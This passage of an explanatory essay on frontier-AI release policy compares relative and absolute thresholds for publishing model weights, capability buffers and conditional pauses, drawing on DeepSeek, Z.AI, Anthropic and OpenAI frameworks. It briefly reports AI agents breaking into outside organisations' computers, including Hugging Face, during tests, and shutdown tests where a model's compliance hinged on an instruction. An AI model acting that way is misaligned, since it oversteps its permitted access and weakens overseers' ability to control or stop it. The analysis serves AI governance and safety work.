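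The same reasoning is harder to apply to a decision to publish. For a thief, a free download is a direct substitute for the stolen model, whereas other people can fine-tune a published model and build tools on it. The published model may also be smaller, cheaper to run or easier to adapt than the stronger one. Two models with the same score can also be more dangerous together than either is alone. If each solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks and their successes are unrelated, an attacker who tries both will solve 64%. Models trained on similar data probably fail at many of the same tasks, so the real gain would be smaller.

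### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for deciding whether to release a model. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute had found safety frameworks to compare at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none at DeepSeek, Z.AI or Alibaba. DeepSeek's new policy is built around published weights, and its levels are relative.

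The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, which Liu describes as people losing the ability to steer, change or shut down a model. DeepSeek's procedure for publishing weights runs roughly as follows:

1. It tests what the model can do in each area, how inclined the model is to do it, and how well the safeguards work. It runs these tests without the guardrails of its hosted service.
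2. It compares the model's ability in each area with two yardsticks, the strongest open-weight model and a reference set of frontier models that companies offer through controlled channels.
3. It gives the model a level from L1 to L3 in each area.
4. From L2 upwards it carries out a red-line analysis, which compares the risk left after safeguards with a limit that DeepSeek has decided not to cross.
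5. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

The following table combines the accounts by Liu, by 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, and by the technology site IT之家.

| Level | Ability in the area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessments |
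| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier set | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, approval by the ethics committee, and consideration of a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier set | A red-line analysis showing a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, recorded internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

At L3, the default changes to withholding a model's weights unless DeepSeek finds the margin in its analysis, so anyone inside the company who wants to publish has to make the case. How large the margin should be is a separate problem. Outsiders will find it hard to check that the margin exists because DeepSeek keeps the record internal.

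The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputy chairs. They come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and Liu reports that the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interest. A committee drawn from the people who build and sell the model is poorly placed to settle that doubt. DeepSeek has shown some willingness to let outsiders examine its models. 程 reports that it commissioned Concordia AI to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 independently, and Concordia AI published the result on 25 November.

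DeepSeek's distinction between ability and inclination is sound for a hosted service, where a model that can deceive people but rarely does so is less worrying than one that deceives them often. Low inclination is less reassuring once the weights are published, because someone who downloads the model can train the inclination into it. Assessments of deliberate misuse should therefore rely mainly on the ability score.

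The choice of models for comparison will matter as much as the levels. DeepSeek can remove the refusals from another company's open model and test it on equal terms, but it usually has to test closed models through their providers' filters. Blocked requests would make those models look weaker and so set the L3 threshold too low, which is an error on the safe side. The L1 threshold could be set too high if DeepSeek compared its own model as released with a rival model that someone had retrained for hacking.

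ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI. While that gap lasts, most DeepSeek models will probably fall into L1 or L2. Many may be L1, since Raschka placed Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro closer to the frontier than six to seven months, and a DeepSeek model weaker than Kimi in a given area would be L1 there. But because DeepSeek sets the level separately for each area, a model with an ordinary overall score could still reach L3 in one area, such as manipulation.

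### The framework of Concordia AI and Z.AI

Concordia AI and Z.AI published their framework, a set of recommendations to developers, a few weeks before DeepSeek's policy. Tse and colleagues take its red lines (unacceptable outcomes) and yellow lines (early warnings) from a companion framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory. They then ask how much earlier a developer should act if it intends to publish the weights.

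To answer this, the developer considers four factors:

- *Deployment environment* is where and how people will run the model. A provider can impose the same conditions on every customer, while a downloaded copy may end up in a hospital, a bank or a criminal's basement.
- *Threat source* is who or what could cause harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and attackers with resources comparable to the developer's own. Publication exposes the model to all of them at once.
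- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do without safeguards, especially at the step that now stops most attackers.
- *Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because companies that sell DNA check what their customers order.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what the fourth can offset. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge the factors together, without a separate pass mark for each.

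That judgement places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the model only if the risk would remain broadly acceptable after other people had removed its refusals or fine-tuned it for harm. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access, for instance by offering the model to vetted researchers or by hosting it while the evaluation of the weights continues. Z.AI took a similar approach with GLM-5.3. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model.

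Practice for open-weight models differs most from practice for closed models in the yellow zone. The usual responses to a yellow warning, such as identity checks and request filters, can't be enforced once the weights are public. An open-weight developer whose model is in the yellow zone therefore shouldn't publish the weights without restriction yet.

Tse and colleagues argue for lower thresholds on the basis of the first two factors. A model with the same measured ability is more likely to cause harm when more people can use it, fewer of them are monitored and anyone can modify it.

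This argument could lead a developer to count the same danger twice. Larch's score of 36 came from a model without refusals. If Larch lowered its threshold because attackers can remove refusals, it would be correcting for a danger already included in the score. The other reasons for lowering the threshold still apply, since nobody will monitor the copies and outsiders will keep improving them. A developer that tests only the released version should lower the threshold much further, and may not know by how much. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between guarded and unguarded versions grows with model size, so a discount that suited a small model could be far too small for a large one.

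Societal resilience is the hardest factor to use. Tse and colleagues observe that the same model could be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. But open weights spread everywhere, so a developer in Beijing that relied on China's good defences would also be giving the model to people who could attack countries without such defences. For a danger that crosses borders, such as a pathogen, the developer would have to plan for the least prepared places. Open weights can also strengthen resilience by helping defenders, and Tse and colleagues suggest that thresholds might rise over time if outside testers find and fix enough problems. Raising them would require evidence that defenders had improved faster than attackers.

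The two Chinese documents also differ on loss of control. DeepSeek tests for it, whereas Tse and colleagues leave it out of the framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, but say they will add it if such evidence appears. Fangcun's shutdown tests give some reason to prefer DeepSeek's choice for now, since the model's good behaviour depended on an instruction that people running their own copies can omit.

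### When the yardstick moves

DeepSeek's levels depend on other companies' releases, so a model's level can fall even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose Larch had used DeepSeek's levels for its first model, which scored 36 after elicitation. If the strongest open-weight model scored 34 and the frontier models 48, Larch's model would be L2 and would need a red-line analysis. If another company then published an open-weight model that scored 38 a week before the committee met, Larch's model would drop to L1, which doesn't require that analysis. All three open models would be too dangerous to publish under Larch's absolute threshold of 30.

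L1 is thus the weakest part of DeepSeek's policy. At L2 and L3, the red line can stop a dangerous model even if many rivals have released similar ones, as long as DeepSeek keeps the line fixed. The policy requires no comparable check at L1, although an ordinary safety assessment might still catch the problem. One careless release by any company would move every weaker model into L1, the level with the fewest checks.

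The L3 line rises whenever a company offers a stronger closed model, even one that criminals can use only through filters and under monitoring. This is a more doubtful reason to move a line. An open model that was L3 in June could be L2 by December because closed models had improved, and it would no longer need a documented safety margin, even if the ability available to criminals had not changed.

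The L3 line can also stop moving. ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American companies kept building new models but waited longer to release them. If DeepSeek counts only models already on offer, the line would then stay still for some time, and Chinese models would reach it sooner unless their progress slowed too. ChinaTalk expects some slowdown, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from.

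A different problem would remain even if every developer measured marginal risk correctly. Small additions accumulate. If each release raises the total risk by a fraction *g*, then after *n* releases the risk is

(1 + *g*)^*n*

times what it was at the start. With ten releases that each add 5%, this is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, so the risk has risen by about 63%. After 15 releases it has more than doubled. Each developer can say truthfully that its own model added only 5%. Tse and colleagues recognise the problem and ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has shifted the appropriate threshold.

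The 5% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. Releases may overlap, with the tenth model mostly helping people the ninth already helped, and better defences could reduce the risk between releases. But a developer would struggle to notice a 5% increase, since even Active Site's laboratory trial could have missed a far larger effect. Successive developers could each find no significant difference from the previous model while the total rose steadily.

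A relative standard makes this easy to overlook because each release resets the baseline. OpenAI avoids the reset in biology by using 2021 tools as its baseline. With a fixed baseline, the tenth model in the series would be assessed on the whole 63%, because it would still be compared with the world before the first model.

Defenders of the relative standard reasonably reply that if a more capable model is already on thousands of hard drives, refusing to publish a weaker one prevents little harm and withholds it from hospitals, researchers and security teams that could use it. A fixed threshold could eventually rule out nearly every useful open model because of a danger that no single developer can now remove. Tse and colleagues apply similar reasoning to how much testing a release needs. They recommend the most intensive evaluation and outside audits for releases that exceed the most capable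 closed models, standard protocols for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below them.

The reply is right about a redundant model, but it is much weaker for one that is slightly better than its rivals or considerably cheaper to run, and developers rarely pay to train a model that offers nothing new. The lighter measures also need a limit, because a model well below the frontier in December 2026 may be more capable than anything that existed when OpenAI ran the gpt-oss tests.

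### Using both standards

The absolute policies already allow for changes in response to rivals. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risk has really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic reserved a similar right in version 2.2 of its policy. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and argue for government regulation.

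These conditions are a reasonable model for open weights too, but OpenAI's last one is hard to apply because a company that publishes weights has few lasting safeguards that could be stronger than a rival's. The exception therefore has to be narrower and should depend mainly on whether the new model adds anything beyond the existing one.

Larch could combine the standards by keeping its absolute threshold of 30 and testing every model against it after removing the refusals, whatever rivals had published. It could publish a model that scored below 30. It wouldn't publish one that scored 30 or more unless an open-weight model that Larch had retrained and tested in the same way was already at least as capable and as cheap to use. Larch would publish its reasons for each exception. It would also compare each model with the best open-weight model from a fixed date, such as 1 January 2027, to check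 whether a series of exceptions had added up to a large increase in capability.

With a score of 36 and a rival at 38, Larch might still publish under this rule, but it would first have to test the rival properly, check the costs and state publicly that both models were above its limit. DeepSeek could get most of the same benefit by extending its red-line analysis to any L1 model when the strongest open-weight model, which the L1 model is compared with, might itself be over the line.

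## How large a capability buffer must be

Larch chose its 20-point buffer, between its threshold of 30 successful break-ins and the dangerous level of 50, by judgement. Real developers have also found the size of a buffer hard to justify. DeepSeek requires a margin before it publishes its most capable models but hasn't said how large the margin must be. Anthropic gave a number and later withdrew it.

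### Why developers act early

A serious test takes time, partly because testers usually have to fine-tune the model first. Developers therefore test at intervals, and a model in training can pass the dangerous level between tests. Anthropic (2023) gave this as the reason for the buffer in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

A developer also needs time to respond to a bad result. It may have to build filters, set up monitoring or tighten security around the weights, and the model keeps improving if training continues in the meantime.

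People who use a model later also tend to get more out of it than its testers did, because they have longer to experiment and better tools appear. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for conservative tests because outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing them. It makes an exception for AI research, where Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does.

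### The 6x buffer

Anthropic measured its buffer in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective compute has risen by a factor of *K* if a new model performs as well as the old one would have with *K* times the training computation. Suppose Larch trains a new model with five times as much computation as the last one, using methods that need only a third as much computation for the same result. The new model has 5 × 3 = 15 times the effective compute.

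In 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to trigger below the level of ability that worried it, and aimed for a gap of 6x.

Suppose the dangerous level is 60 units of effective compute, so that the tests trigger at 10. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 9.9 units and it just passes. The next test comes at about 40 units and triggers. That leaves a factor of 1.5 before 60, so training can continue safely during the tests.

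The 6x buffer left little room for improvements that later users might make to a model. Anthropic addressed this separately by counting a model as dangerous if further work, costing less than 1% of what its training cost, could make it dangerous. But this covered only the best methods Anthropic knew of at the time. Because methods for improving finished models were developing quickly, Anthropic expected more dangerous models might need tests at every 2x increase, or a wider buffer.

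### What replaced it

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy. It had finished its latest tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the 6x buffer. Anthropic said its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

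In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the 6x figure and lengthened the three-month interval to six months, because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. The 2025 version kept the 4x interval and required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", meaning methods that a moderately resourced group could use. Anthropic said it included headroom in case someone stole a model and improved it in the following months, but admitted that such gains were very hard to estimate. If a model was just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual 4x.

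Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has neither a compute interval nor a numerical buffer. The company now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

Google DeepMind has relied on early-warning tests since its first framework, and promised to run them often enough to be warned before a model reached a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2024). It now sets an alert threshold for each critical level, meant to flag a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. If progress makes its "safety buffer" too small, it can test more often or move the alert threshold. In April 2026 it also added lower levels in some areas, to catch significant risks before they become severe.

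| Policy | When a full assessment is due | Stated buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute and every three months | 6x in effective compute |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | After a 4x increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods | "Sufficiently" far below the threshold, with no figure |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A risk report every three to six months, and an analysis when a significantly more capable model is released | None |
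| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and again for later versions that are materially more capable | An adjustable safety buffer, with no figure |

Anthropic was right not to claim a precision it did not have. But outsiders cannot check whether a model is "sufficiently" far from danger in the way they could check whether a test had established a 6x margin. Anthropic's own review, for example, found one area where the tests were not designed to establish that margin.

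Neither company has set a wider buffer for published weights. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework even lets the company openly release weights that have reached a critical level if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Tse and colleagues argue for a different margin of safety when a developer publishes weights, but they don't give a number.

### A formula for the buffer

The reasons for acting early can be combined in a simple formula. It is an illustration and appears in none of these policies:

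buffer = growth between tests × growth while safeguards are built × later elicitation gains.

Each term is a ratio of effective compute, so the terms multiply. If a model's effective compute grows 4x before the next test and 2x while its developer builds safeguards, it grows 8x in total.

The first two terms depend on how fast effective compute is growing. If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year. The time for a 4x increase is then

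log 4 ÷ log 15 = 0.51 years,

or about six months. If algorithms improve 6x a year, effective compute grows 30x and the interval shrinks to about five months.

These rates are plausible, though the evidence for them is a few years old. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given result halves about every eight months, an improvement of 2.8x a year. Their uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to between 1.8x and 5.3x a year, so 6x is slightly above it. Anthropic uses 3x for each rate in a worked example that it doesn't present as an estimate. Together these would give 9x a year, or 4x in nearly eight months.

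All of these are averages over successive models, and growth within a single training run is much faster. If Larch trains a model for 100 days at a steady rate, the model's training compute quadruples between day 25 and day 100. A developer that tested only twice a year could finish the run without testing the model at any point during that increase.

Suppose, then, that Larch is training a model that it will host. It tests at every 4x and needs three months to build stronger filters, during which effective compute grows about 2x. After release it retests the model every six months. If better prompting, tools and fine-tuning improve what people can get from the model by 3x a year, an invented figure, they add about 1.7x between retests. The buffer is then

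4 × 2 × 1.7 ≈ 14.

This is more than twice Anthropic's 6x. Larch could halve it to about 7 by stopping training as soon as a test triggers, because the model would not grow while Larch built the filters. A developer willing to pause can therefore use a smaller buffer.

A fixed testing schedule works only while the pace of progress stays the same. Anthropic defines a doubling of the rate of progress as two years' worth of gains in one year. Gains of 15x a year would then become 225x, and a model could gain 15x between tests six months apart, instead of about 4x. Larch would have to test twice as often to keep the same buffer.

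### Published weights keep improving

When Larch retests its hosted model and finds that users can now get more from it, it can add filters or withdraw the model. Anthropic's 2023 plan for such a discovery was to stop offering the model to new customers, check existing uses for serious risks and add safeguards. None of these steps affects copies people have already downloaded, so the last term in the formula keeps growing as long as people use the weights.

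The next table extends the example, still assuming later gains of 3x a year.

| Time over which later gains accumulate | Later gains | Whole buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Six months (a hosted model between retests) | 1.7x | 14x |
| One year | 3x | 24x |
| Two years | 9x | 72x |
| Three years | 27x | 216x |

A developer that publishes weights can reduce the first two terms to 1 by testing the exact version it will publish and changing nothing afterwards. The buffer then equals the later gains alone. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers test again after any material change in the training data, the later training, the model's tools or the release method. Under this rule, Larch could not rely on a test it had run for a hosted service to justify publishing the weights.

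*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) provides measured gains to compare with the assumed 3x a year. It reviewed methods for improving finished models, including better prompting, tools and fine-tuning, and converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced the same result. Most of the methods were worth more than 5x, and some more than 20x, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The review drew on published results for tasks that suited each method, so the figures may be too high for other tasks. Some methods also overlap, and a good tester will already have used many of them. Even so, a single new method of this kind could use up almost all of a 6x buffer.

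If effective compute at the frontier grows 15x a year, it grows 5x in about seven months and 20x in about 13. A developer that wanted a buffer of 5x to 20x would have to stop publishing stronger weights seven to 13 months before frontier models were due to reach the dangerous level. The open Chinese models in AISI's hacking tests were four to seven months behind the frontier. If the best closed model had just become dangerous, open models with that lag would already be inside even the smaller buffer. This comparison is rough because it treats months of lag as months of growth in effective compute.

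### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 show how much additional training can improve a model. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), both use the same base model, and all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, the training that follows the first, most expensive stage.

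| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding software flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Building an attack on a known flaw | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Exploit tasks solved, out of 869 | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Exploit tasks solved, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |

The gains were largest in turning flaws into working attacks, which matters more to a criminal than finding them. Someone who looked only at CyberGym would have seen a modest improvement. Z.AI wrote that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected.

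All the figures are Z.AI's own. For ExploitBench, the model card describes the test settings for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2, so some of the difference may come from how Z.AI ran the tests. The score also gives credit for partial progress and combines what the model achieved over three runs of each task, so 54.4% does not mean that the model completed more than half of the attacks.

It is also unclear how much of the gain an outsider could have achieved. Z.AI has more skill and computing power than most attackers, and the model card doesn't give the cost of the extra training. gmagazine, a technology site, reports that Z.AI added data about finding vulnerabilities, expecting only that the model would reason better about single flaws. So the gain may come partly from new material, and better prompting of GLM-5.2 might not have produced it. The model's size is another obstacle. Cornelißen (2026),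 in *GLM-5.3*, says the full model has 753 billion parameters and the often-quoted figure of 320 billion is for a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. The full model takes up 1,508 gigabytes, or 217 in its most compressed form, and training a model takes more memory than running it.

These obstacles would stop most individuals, but a company or a government could overcome them. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 in June, so a well-resourced group could have trained it further without anything more from Z.AI, and then republished the result.

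Larch's team published a model that scored 22, below the threshold of 30. If two more months of training added 30 points, as they did on ExploitBench, the model would reach 52 and pass the dangerous level of 50. Larch's test is invented and differs from ExploitBench, so the scores are not directly comparable. But a buffer of 20 points would not have absorbed the change that a real developer produced between June and August.

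### Does effective compute measure the right thing?

Effective compute describes a model's general progress, but a developer needs to know about particular abilities. The two GLM models had the same base model, so a measurement taken at the end of pretraining would have shown no growth between them. In 2025, Anthropic called the measurement of effective compute an open research question, and tracked improvements in fine-tuning by how much time had passed because it had no better way to measure them.

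The problem appears as soon as a developer tries to convert a buffer into a test score. Suppose that each 4x in effective compute had raised the scores of Larch's earlier models by 10 points. To allow for 27x of later gains, Larch would need a buffer of

10 × (log 27 ÷ log 4) ≈ 24 points,

so it would lower its threshold from 50 − 20 = 30 to 50 − 24 = 26. It could still publish the model that scored 22. If it instead allowed for the 30-point rise on ExploitBench, the threshold would be 20 and it could not.

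Effective compute is still useful for deciding when to test, because a large general improvement is a good reason to look for dangerous ones. Larch should not use it to judge how far a model is from danger. Instead, it should fine-tune its own earlier models for hacking, measure how many points they gain, and base the buffer on the larger gains. Larch also needs a calendar trigger for testing, to catch improvements like GLM-5.3's that involve no new base model.

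### Sudden jumps

A buffer also works only if models' abilities grow gradually enough for a test to detect them before they reach the dangerous level. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but that precise predictions might become necessary later. If an ability appeared all at once, a model could pass every test with a score of zero until it had already reached the dangerous level.

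Some jumps in scores come from the way a test counts success. If an attack has 32 independent steps that must all succeed, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack with probability 0.9³², or about 3%. If its success rate per step rises by eight percentage points, to 98%, the probability becomes 0.98³², or about 52%.

Larch can get warning of this kind of jump by setting an early alert on the success rate per step. The alert doesn't help when a new training method improves many steps at once, or when nobody has identified the step that matters. Testing more often during training helps in both cases, but it can't give warning of methods invented after the weights are public. Only a wider buffer, or a decision not to publish, protects against those.

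### The cost of a wide buffer

At 15x a year, a buffer of 216x amounts to two years of progress, so a developer would have to withhold even models about as capable as the best ones available two years before the frontier reached the dangerous level. Most of the withheld models would probably never have caused serious harm. The public would lose the benefits of these models, and the developer would lose users to less cautious competitors.

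However, later gains may matter for less than three years, because attackers have little reason to keep improving an old model once they can download a stronger one. If Larch expects a stronger model to be available for download within a year, it can plan for one year of gains. But Larch would then be relying on other developers to publish something more dangerous, so the argument is weak when its own model would be the strongest available.

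A developer can better narrow the buffer by testing more thoroughly. If Larch's testers have already fine-tuned the model for hacking, given it good tools and allowed many attempts, their score already includes many of the gains that outsiders would make. The buffer then has to cover only later gains. Thorough testing costs money, but it lets a developer publish models that it would have to withhold after a crude test.

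Developers can also correct a buffer that proves too wide. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company could design new tests and resume training if a model triggered a test but closer analysis showed it was not near the dangerous level. Anthropic first had to update the policy, with its board's approval and after consulting a separate trust that oversees the company. Google DeepMind can likewise move an alert threshold if a model reaches it but turns out to be far from the critical level.

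This flexibility is reasonable, but a developer will feel the most pressure to decide that a test is too strict just after its new model has failed it. Anthropic's procedural requirements were a sensible protection against this. For published weights, the developer should also state the new evidence and have someone outside the company check it before the release, because it cannot restore the old buffer afterwards.

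The right width for the buffer also differs between areas. The GLM results show large gains in hacking from further training, and repeated hacking attempts are easy to make. In biology, better prompting doesn't remove the need for laboratory work. A developer could reasonably leave a wider buffer for hacking, measured by how often a model succeeds, and still be stricter about biology overall because the worst outcome there is much more serious.

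## Pausing when a threshold is reached

A buffer gives a developer time to respond to a bad test result. The most drastic response is to stop work on the model until it is safe to continue. In 2023 Anthropic promised to do this whenever its models' abilities got ahead of its safeguards, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. A few months later Anthropic and OpenAI both halted some of their work anyway, mostly because their models had got into other organisations' computers.

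### The parts of a pause

A threshold-based pause needs a trigger, a list of activities that must stop, someone with the authority to stop them, and a condition for starting again. When Larch's first model scored 36, above the threshold of 30, the company stopped publication until a version scored below 30. It did not stop training the model or using it internally.

The activities that should stop depend on the danger. Stopping sales and publication protects people from anyone who would buy or download the model to misuse it. A model that can act through software tools may also do damage while the developer is testing it, so internal use may have to stop too. Stopping training keeps the model from becoming more dangerous during the pause.

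Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), an idea it borrowed from American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company placed its own models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and gather resources. If a test suggested that a model was nearing the next level, Anthropic would respond as follows:

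1. If the security measures for that level were ready, it would switch them on and continue training.
2. If they were not ready, it would pause training and study how dangerous the model was.
3. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
4. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and its chief executive and head of security would help decide whether to delete them.

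Deletion is useful only while the company holds every copy of the weights.

A staff member designated as the Responsible Scaling Officer had to make sure that Anthropic followed the policy and report to the board every quarter. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep their access to existing models. The financial promise is sensible, because a company that would go bankrupt if it paused has a strong reason to conclude that its model is safe.

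### Why training may have to stop

Training a model can be unsafe even if the developer never releases it, because the weights could be stolen, and stolen weights are as far beyond the developer's control as published ones.

For this reason, Anthropic promised to strengthen its security before it trained an ASL-3 model, not just before it sold one. The security had to make criminals and terrorists unlikely to steal the weights, and make theft expensive even for a government. Anthropic ignored a model's refusals when deciding whether it counted as ASL-3, because a thief could cheaply train them away. OpenAI later did much the same when it tested gpt-oss.

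The policy also covered open release. Before Anthropic offered an ASL-3 model in any form, experts had to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it. Anthropic warned that this test might be difficult or impossible to pass if it published the model's weights. After a pause at ASL-3, the company could therefore be allowed to host a model but still be barred indefinitely from publishing it.

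A company that intends to publish its model's weights still has reason to guard them until it has finished testing, because the results may lead it to withhold them. If the weights were stolen first, it would no longer have that choice.

Models can also do harm before anyone steals or releases them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a pause that covered only releases would not have prevented the break-in.

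### Stopping on evidence or by date

In March 2023 an open letter called on all developers to stop training the most powerful models for six months. The timing of such a pause doesn't depend on what the latest models can do, so it could come years before any model is dangerous or end just before one appears. A threshold-based pause stops work only when there is evidence of danger, and causes little disruption if the danger never materialises.

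A conditional pause may also be easier to agree on than an immediate one. Suppose one person thinks there is a 50% chance that next year's models will help terrorists make a biological weapon, and another puts the chance at 1%. They will probably disagree about stopping now, but both could accept a rule that developers must stop if a model turns out to have this ability. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, made this argument in a 2023 essay, *We're Not Ready*. He expected a much broader consensus for conditional pauses than for an immediate one, and hoped that this consensus would lead to well-enforced regulation.

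A threshold also gives developers a reason to work on safeguards. A developer whose security is ready when its model reaches the threshold can continue, while one that has neglected security must stop and catch up. A six-month pause would delay both equally.

These arguments depend on having a good test. The two people in the example have agreed on what to do about a dangerous model, but may still disagree about whether a particular model is dangerous. The person who was more worried at the start will probably want a lower threshold.

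### Early objections

From the beginning, critics doubted Anthropic's promise to pause. Its triggers relied on vague words such as "substantially", and Anthropic itself chose the tests, ran them and decided what the results meant.

Anthropic could also change the policy. One critic in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, because if they didn't, they would rewrite the rule. The board had to approve any change after consulting the trust that oversees the company, and Anthropic had to publish the change before acting on it. But a determined company could meet these requirements in a few weeks.

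Another objection was that the policy listed safeguards for each level without stating how high a chance of disaster Anthropic would accept once they were in place. If filters cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 1%, for example, a policy that requires filters would allow the model's release, even though a cap of 0.1% a year would forbid it. The best defence of Anthropic's approach is that nobody can yet estimate such chances well, but stating a limit would at least have made the company explain why it thought the safeguards were enough.

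Some critics wanted governments to limit the computing power that companies could use to train a model. Such a limit is easy to define and doesn't require testing for dangerous abilities, but it is crude. Z.AI made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 without training a new base model, so a limit on the first stage of training would not have covered the change. Another participant in the same discussion had seen almost no political support for such limits.

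### Exceptions for rivals

Under its first policy, Anthropic would not count what other companies' models already made possible when it assessed how much danger a model added. Anthropic wrote that this was to avoid a "race to the bottom". The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe.

Later policies allowed wider exceptions. Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance organisation GovAI, describe this change at Anthropic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

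| Policy | Promise | When rivals' behaviour could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release until the required safeguards are ready | In an extreme emergency, after consulting governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | As before | If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Have sufficient safeguards before releasing a High model, and also while developing a Critical one | If another developer released a High model without comparable safeguards |
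| Anthropic, February 2026 | Maintain the existing ASL-3 protections | Anthropic plans to adopt many stronger measures only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |

OpenAI's exception was narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception because it required a rival to have released a model, not just be close to having one. But either exception could let a company resume work without meeting the original condition for ending a pause, even with the conditions OpenAI attached to its own.

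The exceptions also apply when a pause would harm a company most. A company far ahead of its rivals can stop for a few months without losing much, but one that a careless rival is about to overtake could lose customers and influence by stopping, and the exception lets it continue. A promise with such an exception therefore binds a company mainly when keeping it would do the company little harm. Karnofsky had recommended escape clauses because he feared that responsible companies would otherwise hold back while irresponsible ones rushed ahead. That danger is real, but a government relying on such a promise should know how conditional it is.

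### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without being sure whether the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold for chemical and biological weapons. As a precaution, it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, which included input and output filters and stronger security for the weights. Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic did not have to pause.

This was the policy's best result. Anthropic says that the need to comply pushed it to develop more accurate filters, and that it could introduce the safeguards at reasonable cost. It also reports that some other companies have adopted similar filters for biological weapons. The threat of a pause therefore produced these benefits without an actual pause.

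But Anthropic also narrowed the security standard that month. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and called the revision minor. It may have had good reasons, since an expert employee with legitimate access is very hard to stop. Still, a company approaching a threshold can avoid a pause either by improving its safeguards or by requiring less of them.

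The next threshold, for automated AI research, was harder to judge. A model would reach it if it could do all the work of one of Anthropic's junior researchers. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this, but admitted that this had become increasingly difficult to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. Two weeks later, its new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, at which AI would double the pace of AI progress.

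### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

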